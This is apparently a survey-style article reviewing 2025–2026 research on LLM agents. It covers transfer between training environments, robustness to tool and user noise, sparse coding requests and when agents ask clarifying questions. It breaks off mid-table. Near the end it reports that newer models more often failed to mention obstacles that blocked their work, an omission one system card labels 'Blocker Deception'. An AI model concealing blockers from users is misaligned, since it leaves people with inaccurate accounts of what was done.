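On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in each of the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 points where it trained and 3.3 in each of the others. The 3B model improved most when it trained in ALFWorld, gaining 78.6 points there and an average of 4.9 elsewhere. Across both models, training in one environment raised the score in another in 28 of 40 cases and lowered it in 12.

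The largest positive transfer in the table, 18.5 points, was from SearchQA to WebShop, both of which involve searching. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search box and then pick a wrong item from the long list of results. After SearchQA training, it wrote shorter queries and found the relevant details. Transfer to SearchQA was small. An agent trained in ALFWorld, for example, kept repeating almost the same search when answering questions.

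Agents trained in other environments also transferred poorly to ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" to every invalid command. An agent that has learned a different set of commands gets no hint about how to correct itself.

Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the 3B model's from 15.3 to 28.4. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think the 7B model came to depend on this list and could not produce valid actions without it. If so, it learned a habit that works only in the training environment. But the 3B model received the same lists and still improved. The difference between the models could be due to size or to chance. Averaging eight attempts makes the test more precise, but it does not show how much the result would vary if the researchers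 trained the model again.

Xi and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failures by type. In WebShop, contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere. In every environment, more than 10% of errors involved an agent settling on an answer without checking it.

### Training in several environments

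A developer who knows where an agent will work can train it there as well. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model mostly kept what it had learned in the first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost the same as before, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there. Its score in the first environment fell most, by 9.3 points, when it trained in TextCraft and then SearchQA.

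Xi and colleagues say that this sequential training generally matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone, but their detailed results are a little less favourable. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent trained in both environments scored lower in the second than an agent trained only there, usually by less than 5 points. It scored higher in the other 5 pairs. The largest shortfall was 13.2 points, for an agent trained in ALFWorld and then in BabyAI.

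Training in two environments did not reliably prepare an agent for a third. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in SearchQA and then BabyAI scored 25.0 in TextCraft, while one trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6.

The researchers also trained an agent on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments, and it did well in all of them. Agents trained on the five in sequence reached about the same level, although they forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA during training. One small model can therefore learn to do well in all five environments, but these results do not show whether it would do well in a new one, because the researchers did not hold any environment out of training.

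### When training narrows what an agent tries

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can still learn if it sometimes finds a solution by chance. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can reduce the range of solutions an agent finds even while its average score improves. They trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on the puzzles Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and Sudoku.

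One experiment compared pass@1, the share of puzzles an agent solves in a single attempt, with pass@8, the share it solves at least once in eight attempts. Suppose an agent has a 16% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt, so that it solves about 75% of them within eight attempts. If training makes it certain to solve a quarter of the puzzles and unable to solve the rest, pass@1 rises from 16% to 25%, but pass@8 falls from about 75% to 25%.

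Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed a similar pattern in Sokoban, where training raised its pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. Across the four models in Sokoban and FrozenLake, pass@1 rose in all eight cases and pass@8 fell in six. Sudoku differed because most of the models solved nothing before or after ordinary training. In ALFWorld and WebShop, pass@1 and pass@8 rose together.

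Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the environment's states look to the model, which they measured by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word, part of a word or symbol). For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 7 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Each cell of a Sokoban board contains one of seven symbols, so someone who knew the symbols and guessed at random would score 7. The 1.5B model's perplexity on Sokoban was 163.9, because it also gave probability to many tokens that never appear on a board. Its perplexity on FrozenLake was 187.1, while random guessing would score 6. The descriptions in ALFWorld and WebShop are close to ordinary English and had perplexities below 12.

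The researchers acknowledge that perplexity is only a rough proxy for familiarity. Sudoku's perplexity was 15.5, not much higher than in the two easier environments, and Sudoku counts as unfamiliar only when that figure is compared with the five possible values of a cell. The puzzles also demand more exact spatial planning than shopping does, which could explain part of the difference.

The proposed remedy, called SPA, teaches the model how the environment works before rewarding it for success:

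1. The researchers add the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the symbols on the board. In Sokoban this reduces perplexity from 163.9 to 19.6.
2. The untrained model plays the game. Before each move it writes down the current state and predicts the next one.
3. A program replaces these descriptions with the true states from the simulator.
4. The model trains on the corrected records, so it learns to predict what its moves will do.
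5. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

In POMDP terms, the model learns about states and transitions before it learns which actions earn reward. The table shows the 1.5B model's pass@1 and pass@8 as percentages.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
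| The same, with coordinates | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

Several controls suggest that accurate knowledge of the environment matters. Training collapsed when random numbers replaced the true coordinates, so a more familiar format was not enough. Sokoban pass@1 was only 39.2% when the model trained on its own uncorrected descriptions of the states, and 20.2% when it trained on records of random moves. Agents trained with SPA also visited fewer states in total than ordinary agents, but more of the states that lead to a solution.

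However, SPA's gains in one game did not carry over to another. After SPA training in Sokoban, the model scored 15.9% in FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%. It solved only 0.9% of larger Sokoban boards with two boxes. SPA also needs a simulator that reveals the true state, and a shop or a customer does not reveal it. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, and outside the puzzles they tested SPA only on ALFWorld, with a single 0.5B model.

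### Larger models and more varied tasks

Small models remain common in training experiments because reinforcement learning on long tasks is expensive. *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 examples from one tool-use benchmark raised Qwen2.5 models' average scores on benchmarks with different tools by about one point. *CrossEnv* (November 2026) trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks that needed at most 14 tool calls, then tested them on tasks that needed 24 to 28. The 4B and 8B models improved on the longer tasks as training progressed, but the 1.7B model got worse late in training. All three also improved on new combinations of familiar environments, which is an easier test than an entirely new environment.

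*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) measures how gains shrink with distance from the training tasks. The agent trained in computer-generated environments whose rules it had to discover. Its score rose by 0.56 on held-out tasks from the families used in training and by 0.63 on new families of similar problems. It rose by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of tasks that changed the decision structure or limited how much the agent could probe the environment.

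A much larger model also shows some transfer. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion at a time. The 363 training tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and other office tools, but no software engineering. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 turns.

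| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the training kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (varied tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The average gain on the five outside benchmarks was 5.4 points, compared with 17.5 on new tasks similar to those used in training. In absolute terms, the outside gain is close to the 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues found with a 7B model, but here every outside score rose. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model also used a standard testing program in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%, although the training reward did not depend on running tests. Its patches shrank from an average of 416 added lines to 112.

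These results come from one training run, and the researchers, who work at the data company Surge AI, give no confidence intervals. The training environments reused some of Toolathlon's tools, so it was not wholly new to the agent. Some of the gains may come from imitation, because before reinforcement learning the model learned to copy 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6. During reinforcement learning, failed attempts still earned some reward for using tools and finishing normally, which could make an agent more persistent without making it more skilful. Further passes over the same 363 tasks made performance worse. Mehta and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting and suggest that more varied tasks would help more than repetition.

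### Existing agents in unfamiliar software

Developers of the strongest commercial models rarely disclose their training environments, so outsiders cannot run the same experiment on those models. They can instead test finished agents on software that probably played little part in training. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) does this with GauntletBench, a set of 100 tasks in five web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks require agents to follow events over time, interpret graphics and reason about three-dimensional objects.

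The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, whereas people without expertise in the field completed more than 80%. The human result shows that the tasks are feasible without professional knowledge.

The low score does not show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity, because Vysotskyi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that depend heavily on vision. An agent with weak vision could fail them even in an application it had used thousands of times. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test agents on tasks that require the same visual skills in popular software.

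## Experiments that add noise and tool failures to a fixed task

A perturbation test compares an agent's scores on the same task with and without one controlled change. The task has to remain solvable, because otherwise a lower score reveals nothing about the agent. Suppose an airline's agent looks up a baggage allowance and the tool reports three suitcases instead of one. Even a careful agent can catch the error only if another source shows the right number. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal condition by accepting a fault for testing only if ordinary tool calls could reveal the truth before the agent first uses the affected fact.

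### Noisy users and noisy tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 language models in February 2026. They searched logs of conversations between users and agents for kinds of noise that were both common and costly. User noise includes contradictory requests, irrelevant details and changes of subject, as well as vague requests. Tool noise affects what the agent gets back from its tools. In one of their examples, the agent looks up a reservation to find the baggage allowance:

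| Kind of tool noise | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| None | Economy ticket, one bag |
| Failed call | An error message saying that the reservation system is unavailable |
| Missing data | One bag, but no ticket class |
| Wrong facts | First-class ticket, three bags |
| Misleading remark | One bag, with a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more for free |
| Irrelevant data | One bag, among timestamps and system codes |

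A language model writes the noise. Wang and colleagues left its weights alone and adjusted only its instructions, θ, to solve

maximise (drop in the reference agent's score under noise written with θ), provided the task stays solvable

The reference agent is a strong model, such as OpenAI's o3. The most damaging instructions found with it are then used unchanged for every model, because noise that disrupts a strong agent is expected to disrupt others too.

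They added the noise to τ²-bench (airline and retail customer service), VitaBench (delivery and in-store services) and two sets of questions that require searching. The table shows success rates on τ²-bench for some of the models, averaged over four attempts per task.

| Model | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
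| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

o3 lost a smaller share of its τ²-bench score than any other model tested under both kinds of noise, even though the noise was tuned against o3.

Averaged across all the models, tool noise lowered τ²-bench scores by about 35% and user noise by about 11%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a garbled request meant, but not what a database contains. That is plausible, but the gap between the effects of tool noise and user noise depends on the tasks. On VitaBench, the average score fell from 0.41 without noise to 0.32 with tool noise and 0.33 with user noise.

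The benchmark also has a stricter definition of success, under which the path must be valid as well as the outcome:

success = (outcome correct) × (step 1 valid) × (step 2 valid) × … × (step T valid)

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a single invalid step makes the product zero. An agent that guesses "one bag" after its lookup fails has the right answer but fails this test. The test is useful because the same guess would be wrong for the next customer. It is also harsh, because an agent fails for a single wrong step caused by the noise, even if it noticed and corrected the mistake. The main results give one success rate per condition, so they do not show how many correct outcomes came from invalid paths.

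Failed calls were the most damaging kind of tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most damaging kind of user noise. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the start or end. Some of the detailed figures look unreliable. For example, o3's score on delivery tasks rises from 39% to 56% when users add irrelevant information, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has exactly the same six scores as two DeepSeek models on one set of questions, which suggests a copying error.

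### Twenty-two perturbations, sorted by what they change

*AgentNoiseBench* sorts noise by its source. In *AgentRobustBench* (May 2026), Zhou, Yuan and colleagues instead sort it by the part of the POMDP it affects. They applied 22 perturbations to 199 short tasks in which the agent has to call the right tool with the right arguments. They tested 21 models: OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

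| Part | Example | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user asks for "teh type of gene mutaiton" linked to a certain ID | Under 5 points |
| Action | The agent has to add a lunch to a calendar and sees two tools called AddAgenda, one of them defective | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | The user asks for a cost-effective option, and a tool with a cheap-sounding name has a higher listed cost | About 40 points |
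| Transition | The agent looks up the capital of Brazil with the right tool, and the first call times out | About 30 points |

In the first example, the ID is intact and the agent only has to ignore the typos, which nearly every model can do. With only 199 clean tasks, the margin of error on each model's loss is about 7 points, so the losses from observation noise can't be distinguished from zero. In the calendar example, the two tools have the same name, so the agent has to compare their descriptions and parameters. In the cost example, it has to read the listed costs, but models often chose by name. After the timeout, the agent only has to call the tool again.

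Zhou and colleagues put a tool's name and description under "reward" because they describe cost and speed, which determine how good a choice is. Strictly speaking, they are part of the agent's observations, since the agent reads them. The finding that models tolerate observation noise therefore covers typos and paraphrases, but not misleading text in general.

Part of the 40-point loss may also come from the scoring. The largest losses in this group occur when the correct tool has an abbreviated name. In the published example, the agent can choose between "mutation_type.find" and "mut_type.find", and only the second counts as correct. The user's request does not mention cost or speed, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the abbreviated tool.

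The scoring of runtime errors has a similar problem. The agent gets full credit if it calls the correct tool again and none if it gives up. This is reasonable after a timeout, but one of the six errors is a message that the agent's credentials are invalid or expired, and in a real system an identical second call would normally fail too. An agent that reported the problem to the user would be acting sensibly but would score zero. One model with 3 billion parameters made no second call in 47% of its failures after runtime errors, and often told the user to try again later.

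Zhou and colleagues matched each perturbation to a bug report on GitHub or to published research. These sources are good evidence that such problems occur, but the match is sometimes distant. In one report, a program waited forever because its developers had set no time limit. In the benchmark, the agent promptly receives a message that the call timed out, which is much easier to handle.

### Errors that look like normal results

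A plausible wrong value is harder for an agent to notice than an explicit error such as a timeout message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how well they recognise bad data.

A study by He and colleagues examined such quiet errors in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. In one fault, the agent tries to change a flight and the tool returns "success", but the reservation stays as it was. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. It is careless if it tells the customer that the flight has changed before checking, whereas if it checks, sees the old flight and still says this, it has disregarded evidence. Both runs end with the same false statement, and an ordinary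 score would not distinguish them.

He and colleagues ran 1,191 tests with faults of this kind. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs, where better reasoning about conflicting evidence could have helped. In the other 27, it arrived afterwards, and the agent needed to check earlier.

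### Frequent failures and how agents plan

A single error shows whether an agent can recover once. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made failures recur by rejecting each tool call with a probability of 10% or 30%. The agent must fill gaps in a timetable or similar grid so that every entry meets its own requirements and the whole grid stays within limits such as a maximum total price.

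Even the 10% rate noticeably lowered the scores of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the only model Yang and colleagues tested this way, and the 30% rate lowered them further. Scores fell most on tasks with more gaps and more misleading options. The model averaged 156 steps per task. An agent making 156 tool calls would face about 16 rejections at the lower rate and 47 at the higher one, and would have less than a one in ten million chance of facing none, so success on a task of that length requires repeated recovery. The experiment covers only course timetables, and the results appear in a colour-coded chart without an overall figure for the loss.

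In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that reconsiders after every step copes better with unreliable tools than one that follows a plan. The agents answered questions using databases and documents. One agent chose each tool call after seeing the result of the previous call. The other wrote a complete plan first and revised it only when a call failed.

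Under normal conditions, the tools worked with imprecise requests. For example, a database tool could accept "employees" when the field was called "employee_counts". In the noisy version, the database tool required the exact name, and the document search tool returned one result instead of ten. Noise hurt the step-by-step agent more in 13 of 20 comparisons (four models on five sets of questions), mostly by small margins, so the results do not support the claim that step-by-step planning is more robust. The step-by-step agent also used two to three times as many tokens.

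Gemini-3-Flash showed the biggest differences. On questions about documents, noise lowered its score by 19.0 points when it planned step by step and by 6.5 when it planned ahead. The step-by-step agent repeated an identical call in 66.9% of the noisy tasks, and the agent with a plan did so in 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan makes an agent less likely to try the same thing again.

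The questions were well defined and the data stable, and the noise mostly produced empty results, which prompted the planning agent to revise its plan. A plausible wrong value would not trigger a revision, so planning ahead could do worse against such errors. More reflection does not reliably help either. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ReliabilityBench, in which agents that reviewed their own failures were less robust under combined noise and tool faults than agents that only alternated between reasoning and acting.

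### Whether stronger models are more robust

Which model looks more robust depends partly on whether one measures the loss in points or as a share of the original score. In *AgentNoiseBench*, GPT-5.2 lost 20 points on τ²-bench under tool noise, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost 16. But GPT-5.2 started much higher, so it lost 25% of its score while DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost 34%. A weak model has fewer successes to lose, which makes it look robust when one counts points. As with any generalisation gap, the score in the harder setting matters more than the size of the loss, and GPT-5.2 had the highest score of all the models tested under tool noise.

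Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They report that reasoning models are often less robust because they build elaborate explanations around the noise instead of ignoring it. In their τ²-bench tests with tool noise, however, six of the eight models they tested both with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning.

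Model size alone seems to give little protection against these disruptions. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models did better on clean tasks but often lost as much as smaller ones. Runtime errors cost Qwen3-32B 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B 29.3. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Tool faults cut the average score for completing tasks from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one. However, about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so the affected tool kept failing however often the agent called it. Some tasks may therefore have become impossible for a model of any size.

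The models in these comparisons were well behind the best of late 2026. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, November 2026) provides newer evidence. The agents had to read files, create an issue, write a report and check the result in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The faults included requests that never reached the server and changes that went through without the agent receiving confirmation. Each model had 96 runs with automatic recovery rules and no further advice. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct final state in 84 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in 67. The two newer models completed every recoverable case with a known outcome.

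Strong recent models can handle at least some tool failures that cause older ones to fail. But the tasks were otherwise easy, because the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, and the harness tracked which actions had really happened and prevented duplicates. Even for a model of late 2026, robustness can depend on a few sentences from the harness. In a separate experiment, Gupta compared a neutral reminder to continue with guidance that listed the unfinished steps. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with the guidance in 17 of 215 pairs of runs and better in none. All 17 cases occurred during bursts of server errors. The guidance also told agents to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, which may have encouraged the model to stop too soon.

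Gupta's results do not establish how such models handle quiet errors, in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong value and the harness does not flag it.

### Sensitivity and expected loss

A 30-point drop under runtime errors does not mean that an agent will do 30 points worse in use. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every run, which is a sensible way to measure an effect precisely with few tasks. The result is the agent's sensitivity: how much it loses when the error occurs. The loss to expect in use also depends on how often it occurs. If disturbances do not interact, then

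expected loss = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + f₃L₃ + …

Here L is the average drop caused by one kind of disturbance, and f is the share of real tasks in which it occurs. Perturbation experiments estimate L. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks involve a runtime error that lowers the score on those tasks by 30 points, and 40% involve typos that lower it by 3 points. The typos then lower the agent's overall score by 1.2 points and the runtime errors by only 0.6, because typos are so much more common.

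Failed tool calls add up over a long task, just as an agent's own errors do. If 1% of calls fail, an agent that makes 5 calls per task will encounter a failure in about 5% of its tasks, and one that makes 50 calls will encounter a failure in about 39%. With the same model and tools, failed calls could therefore lower the success rate of an agent that works for hours much more than that of an agent that mostly answers simple questions.

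The measured value of L may be wrong for real use. Wang and colleagues chose their noise to do as much damage as possible, so ordinary noise of the same kind should usually do less. The errors in *AgentRobustBench* last for one call, whereas a real outage may last for hours and do more damage. The sum also omits disturbances that nobody thought of, which makes the total too low.

Reliable values of f are harder to find. Iannillo and colleagues came closest to a realistic mix of faults. They classified 57,240 GitHub discussions about tools for agents and matched their mix to the relative frequency of the problems people reported. They note that these frequencies do not measure how often tools fail in operation, because people are more likely to report persistent faults that others can reproduce. Gupta likewise warns that injected errors cannot show how often failures occur in use.

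Developers can also reduce f by having the harness handle some errors before the model sees them. In one of Gupta's earlier experiments, GPT-4o mini fully completed 21 of 48 tasks in which the server temporarily refused requests. When the harness automatically retried the refused request once, the same model completed 46.

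## Experiments with missing information and changing constraints

In most perturbation tests, the agent can still find all the information it needs, and the goal doesn't change during the task. Users often don't provide all the information an agent needs, and they or their colleagues may change things while it is working, which can make its earlier observations out of date.

### Requests as people type them

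In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared the tasks in coding benchmarks with real requests from developers. These requests came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers kept the first request in each session if it asked for new code or a bug fix, and removed any text that the user had not written. This left 718 requests. A language model then classified the kinds of information in these requests and in 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

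The table shows the kinds used for bug fixes. The example is a report that Sphinx, a documentation program, stopped with an error because a glossary contained both "MySQL" and "mysql".

| Kind of information | In the full Sphinx report | Real requests that include it | Benchmark problems that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The text of the duplicate-term warning | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | "MySQL" and "mysql" should count as different terms | 5.4% | 73.5% |
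| Reproduction steps | Download a certain project and build its documentation | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment | Operating system, Python and Sphinx versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Anything else | The error had started a few hours earlier | 26.9% | 47.8% |

In the sparse version of this task, the agent receives only the instruction "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning.

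For feature requests, the kinds of information were the feature itself, the motivation for it and anything else. Motivation appeared in 8.9% of real requests and 96.1% of benchmark problems. Across bug fixes and features, 88% of real requests consisted of a problem statement alone or with some miscellaneous detail, compared with 7% of benchmark problems.

The 88% applies only to requests that people typed themselves. Kim and colleagues excluded about a third of the 1,589 requests for code or debugging, which contained text from a language model, mostly plans that Claude Code had written. An agent that starts from such a plan probably has more information. Users can also add details later in the session, which a count of first requests does not include.

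To measure the effect on agents, the researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests. GPT-5.4 divided each original statement into the kinds of information above, keeping the wording intact, and then rephrased the selected parts in the casual, imperative style that most users write in. The repository and the hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted every task three times in each form.

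All seven models did worse on the sparse requests, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1%. Scores dropped more on bug fixes than on feature requests, by an average of 9.1 and 3.7 points respectively. Six of the seven also cost slightly more to run, but their extra searching did not make up for the missing details.

Kim and colleagues then gave four of the models versions with one kind of information removed at a time:

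- Changing only the style made no difference on average for bug fixes and cost 1.8 points for features. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant.
- Removing the miscellaneous details, the environment and the reproduction steps from bug reports cost 1.8 points altogether.
- Removing the desired behaviour after that cost another 8.0 points, with a significant loss for every model.
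- Removing the motivation from feature requests cost 3.4 points on average, but the loss was significant for only one model.

A user who has time to add only one more sentence to a bug report should therefore describe what the program ought to do. These results are averages, so reproduction steps may still be essential for some bugs.

The 6.4-point loss might not apply to other tasks or models. Kim and colleagues could only use tasks whose full versions contained every kind of information, so they started from unusually complete reports. Sparser benchmark problems contain less information to remove. They also did not test the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

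An earlier study, *Saving SWE-bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble what developers type to an agent. Its rewriting changed several properties of a task at once, as Kim and colleagues point out, so it can show that realistic requests are harder, but not whether the missing facts or the style makes them harder. The separate comparisons in *RealSWE* point to the missing facts.

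### Whether agents ask, and what they gain

The agents in *RealSWE* had no one to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) let agents question a simulated user. GPT-4o shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing most code snippets and error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue and the locations of the files to change, and it replied "I don't have that information" to any question that these did not answer.

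In the first experiment, the instructions required the agent to ask questions, so it measured how much the answers helped but not whether an agent would have asked unprompted. Every model did significantly better with questions than without, with relative gains of up to 74%, but none matched its own score with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

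In the second experiment, the agent could choose whether to ask questions. It received either a full or a shortened issue, and the instructions encouraged questions to different degrees. Neutral instructions allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, while strong ones described questions as critical to success. The agent could err by not asking about a shortened issue or by asking about a full one.

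| Model | Did not ask when it should have: neutral | Did not ask when it should have: strong | Asked unnecessarily: neutral | Asked unnecessarily: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

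Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds with strong encouragement. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, whether or not it had the full issue, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that studied the repository longer before asking.

The better agents looked at the code before asking questions. The two Claude Sonnet models asked about four questions per issue, mostly about the behaviour the user wanted and how the program was failing. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions when the instructions required it to ask, including some it could have answered by reading the repository. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know. Llama 3.1 70B asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little from the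 answers.

Getting an answer did not always change what an agent did. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes learned from the user which files to edit and then searched the repository for them anyway. It solved 52.4% of the issues where it had obtained file locations and 55.4% of those where it had not. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% with file locations and 37.9% without them. Since the models chose when to request locations, the two groups of issues may also have differed in difficulty.

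Some agents also succeeded without the missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder filled gaps from its own knowledge, perhaps because its training data included these public repositories. Such guesses would be less reliable in a company's private code. Real users may also be less patient than the simulated user in this experiment. Some simulated customers volunteer facts without being asked, but this simulated user did not.

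These models are old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If it gets no reply, OpenAI says, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits before consequential decisions. OpenAI's description doesn't include a controlled comparison. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges from users' reactions that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Neither source shows how often the newest models ask when they should.

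### When a vague request has several right answers

An agent that fails on a vague request may not be at fault. If the missing fact is in the repository, such as the name of the file to edit, a competent agent should find it. But a user's preference between two reasonable behaviours may not be written down anywhere. If the choice is important and the agent could have asked, guessing is a mistake even if the guess turns out to be right.

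When the agent can't ask for missing details, there may be no single right answer. Given the sparse Sphinx request, one developer might make the program treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as different terms, and another might keep them as one term and suppress the warning. Both patches would stop the error, but the person who reported it wanted the first. A grader that accepts only the behaviour that person wanted partly measures how well the agent guesses.

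This probably accounts for some of the loss in *RealSWE*. At least 45% of the 381 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, where the full version of a task lists the behaviour that the hidden tests check. Removing the desired behaviour from the request can remove part of that list while the tests stay the same. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by showing several developers the rejected patches with only the sparse request, and counting how many they would accept.

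Where the agent can ask, a rough rule follows from the costs. Let p be the probability that its best guess is wrong, L the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

If a question takes the user 2 minutes to answer and a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 15. If the user could correct the mistake in 3 minutes, the agent should ask only when that chance exceeds two thirds. Benchmarks that count only solved tasks ignore the time users spend answering questions, so they can favour agents that ask more than a busy user would tolerate.

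An agent can also finish what it can and report what it assumed or could not complete, so that the user can supply a missing file or correct a wrong assumption. Newer models do not necessarily do this more reliably. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for these omissions, though an omission alone does not establish an intention to deceive. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

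### Help that the agent has to find

Agents can find some missing information by searching a library. Many harnesses now offer skills, which are text files with instructions for a particular kind of work, such as using a certain data service. The usual test, SkillsBench, gives the agent skills that people have selected for the task. One task is to identify days of flooding at river gauges. Its three skills together come close to a worked solution, since they contain the interface for downloading water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and code for picking out the flood days.

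The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions* describes an experiment by researchers at UC Santa Barbara, MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. They collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and made the conditions more realistic one step at a time. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code.

| Condition | Tasks passed | Gain over having no skills |
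|---|---|---|
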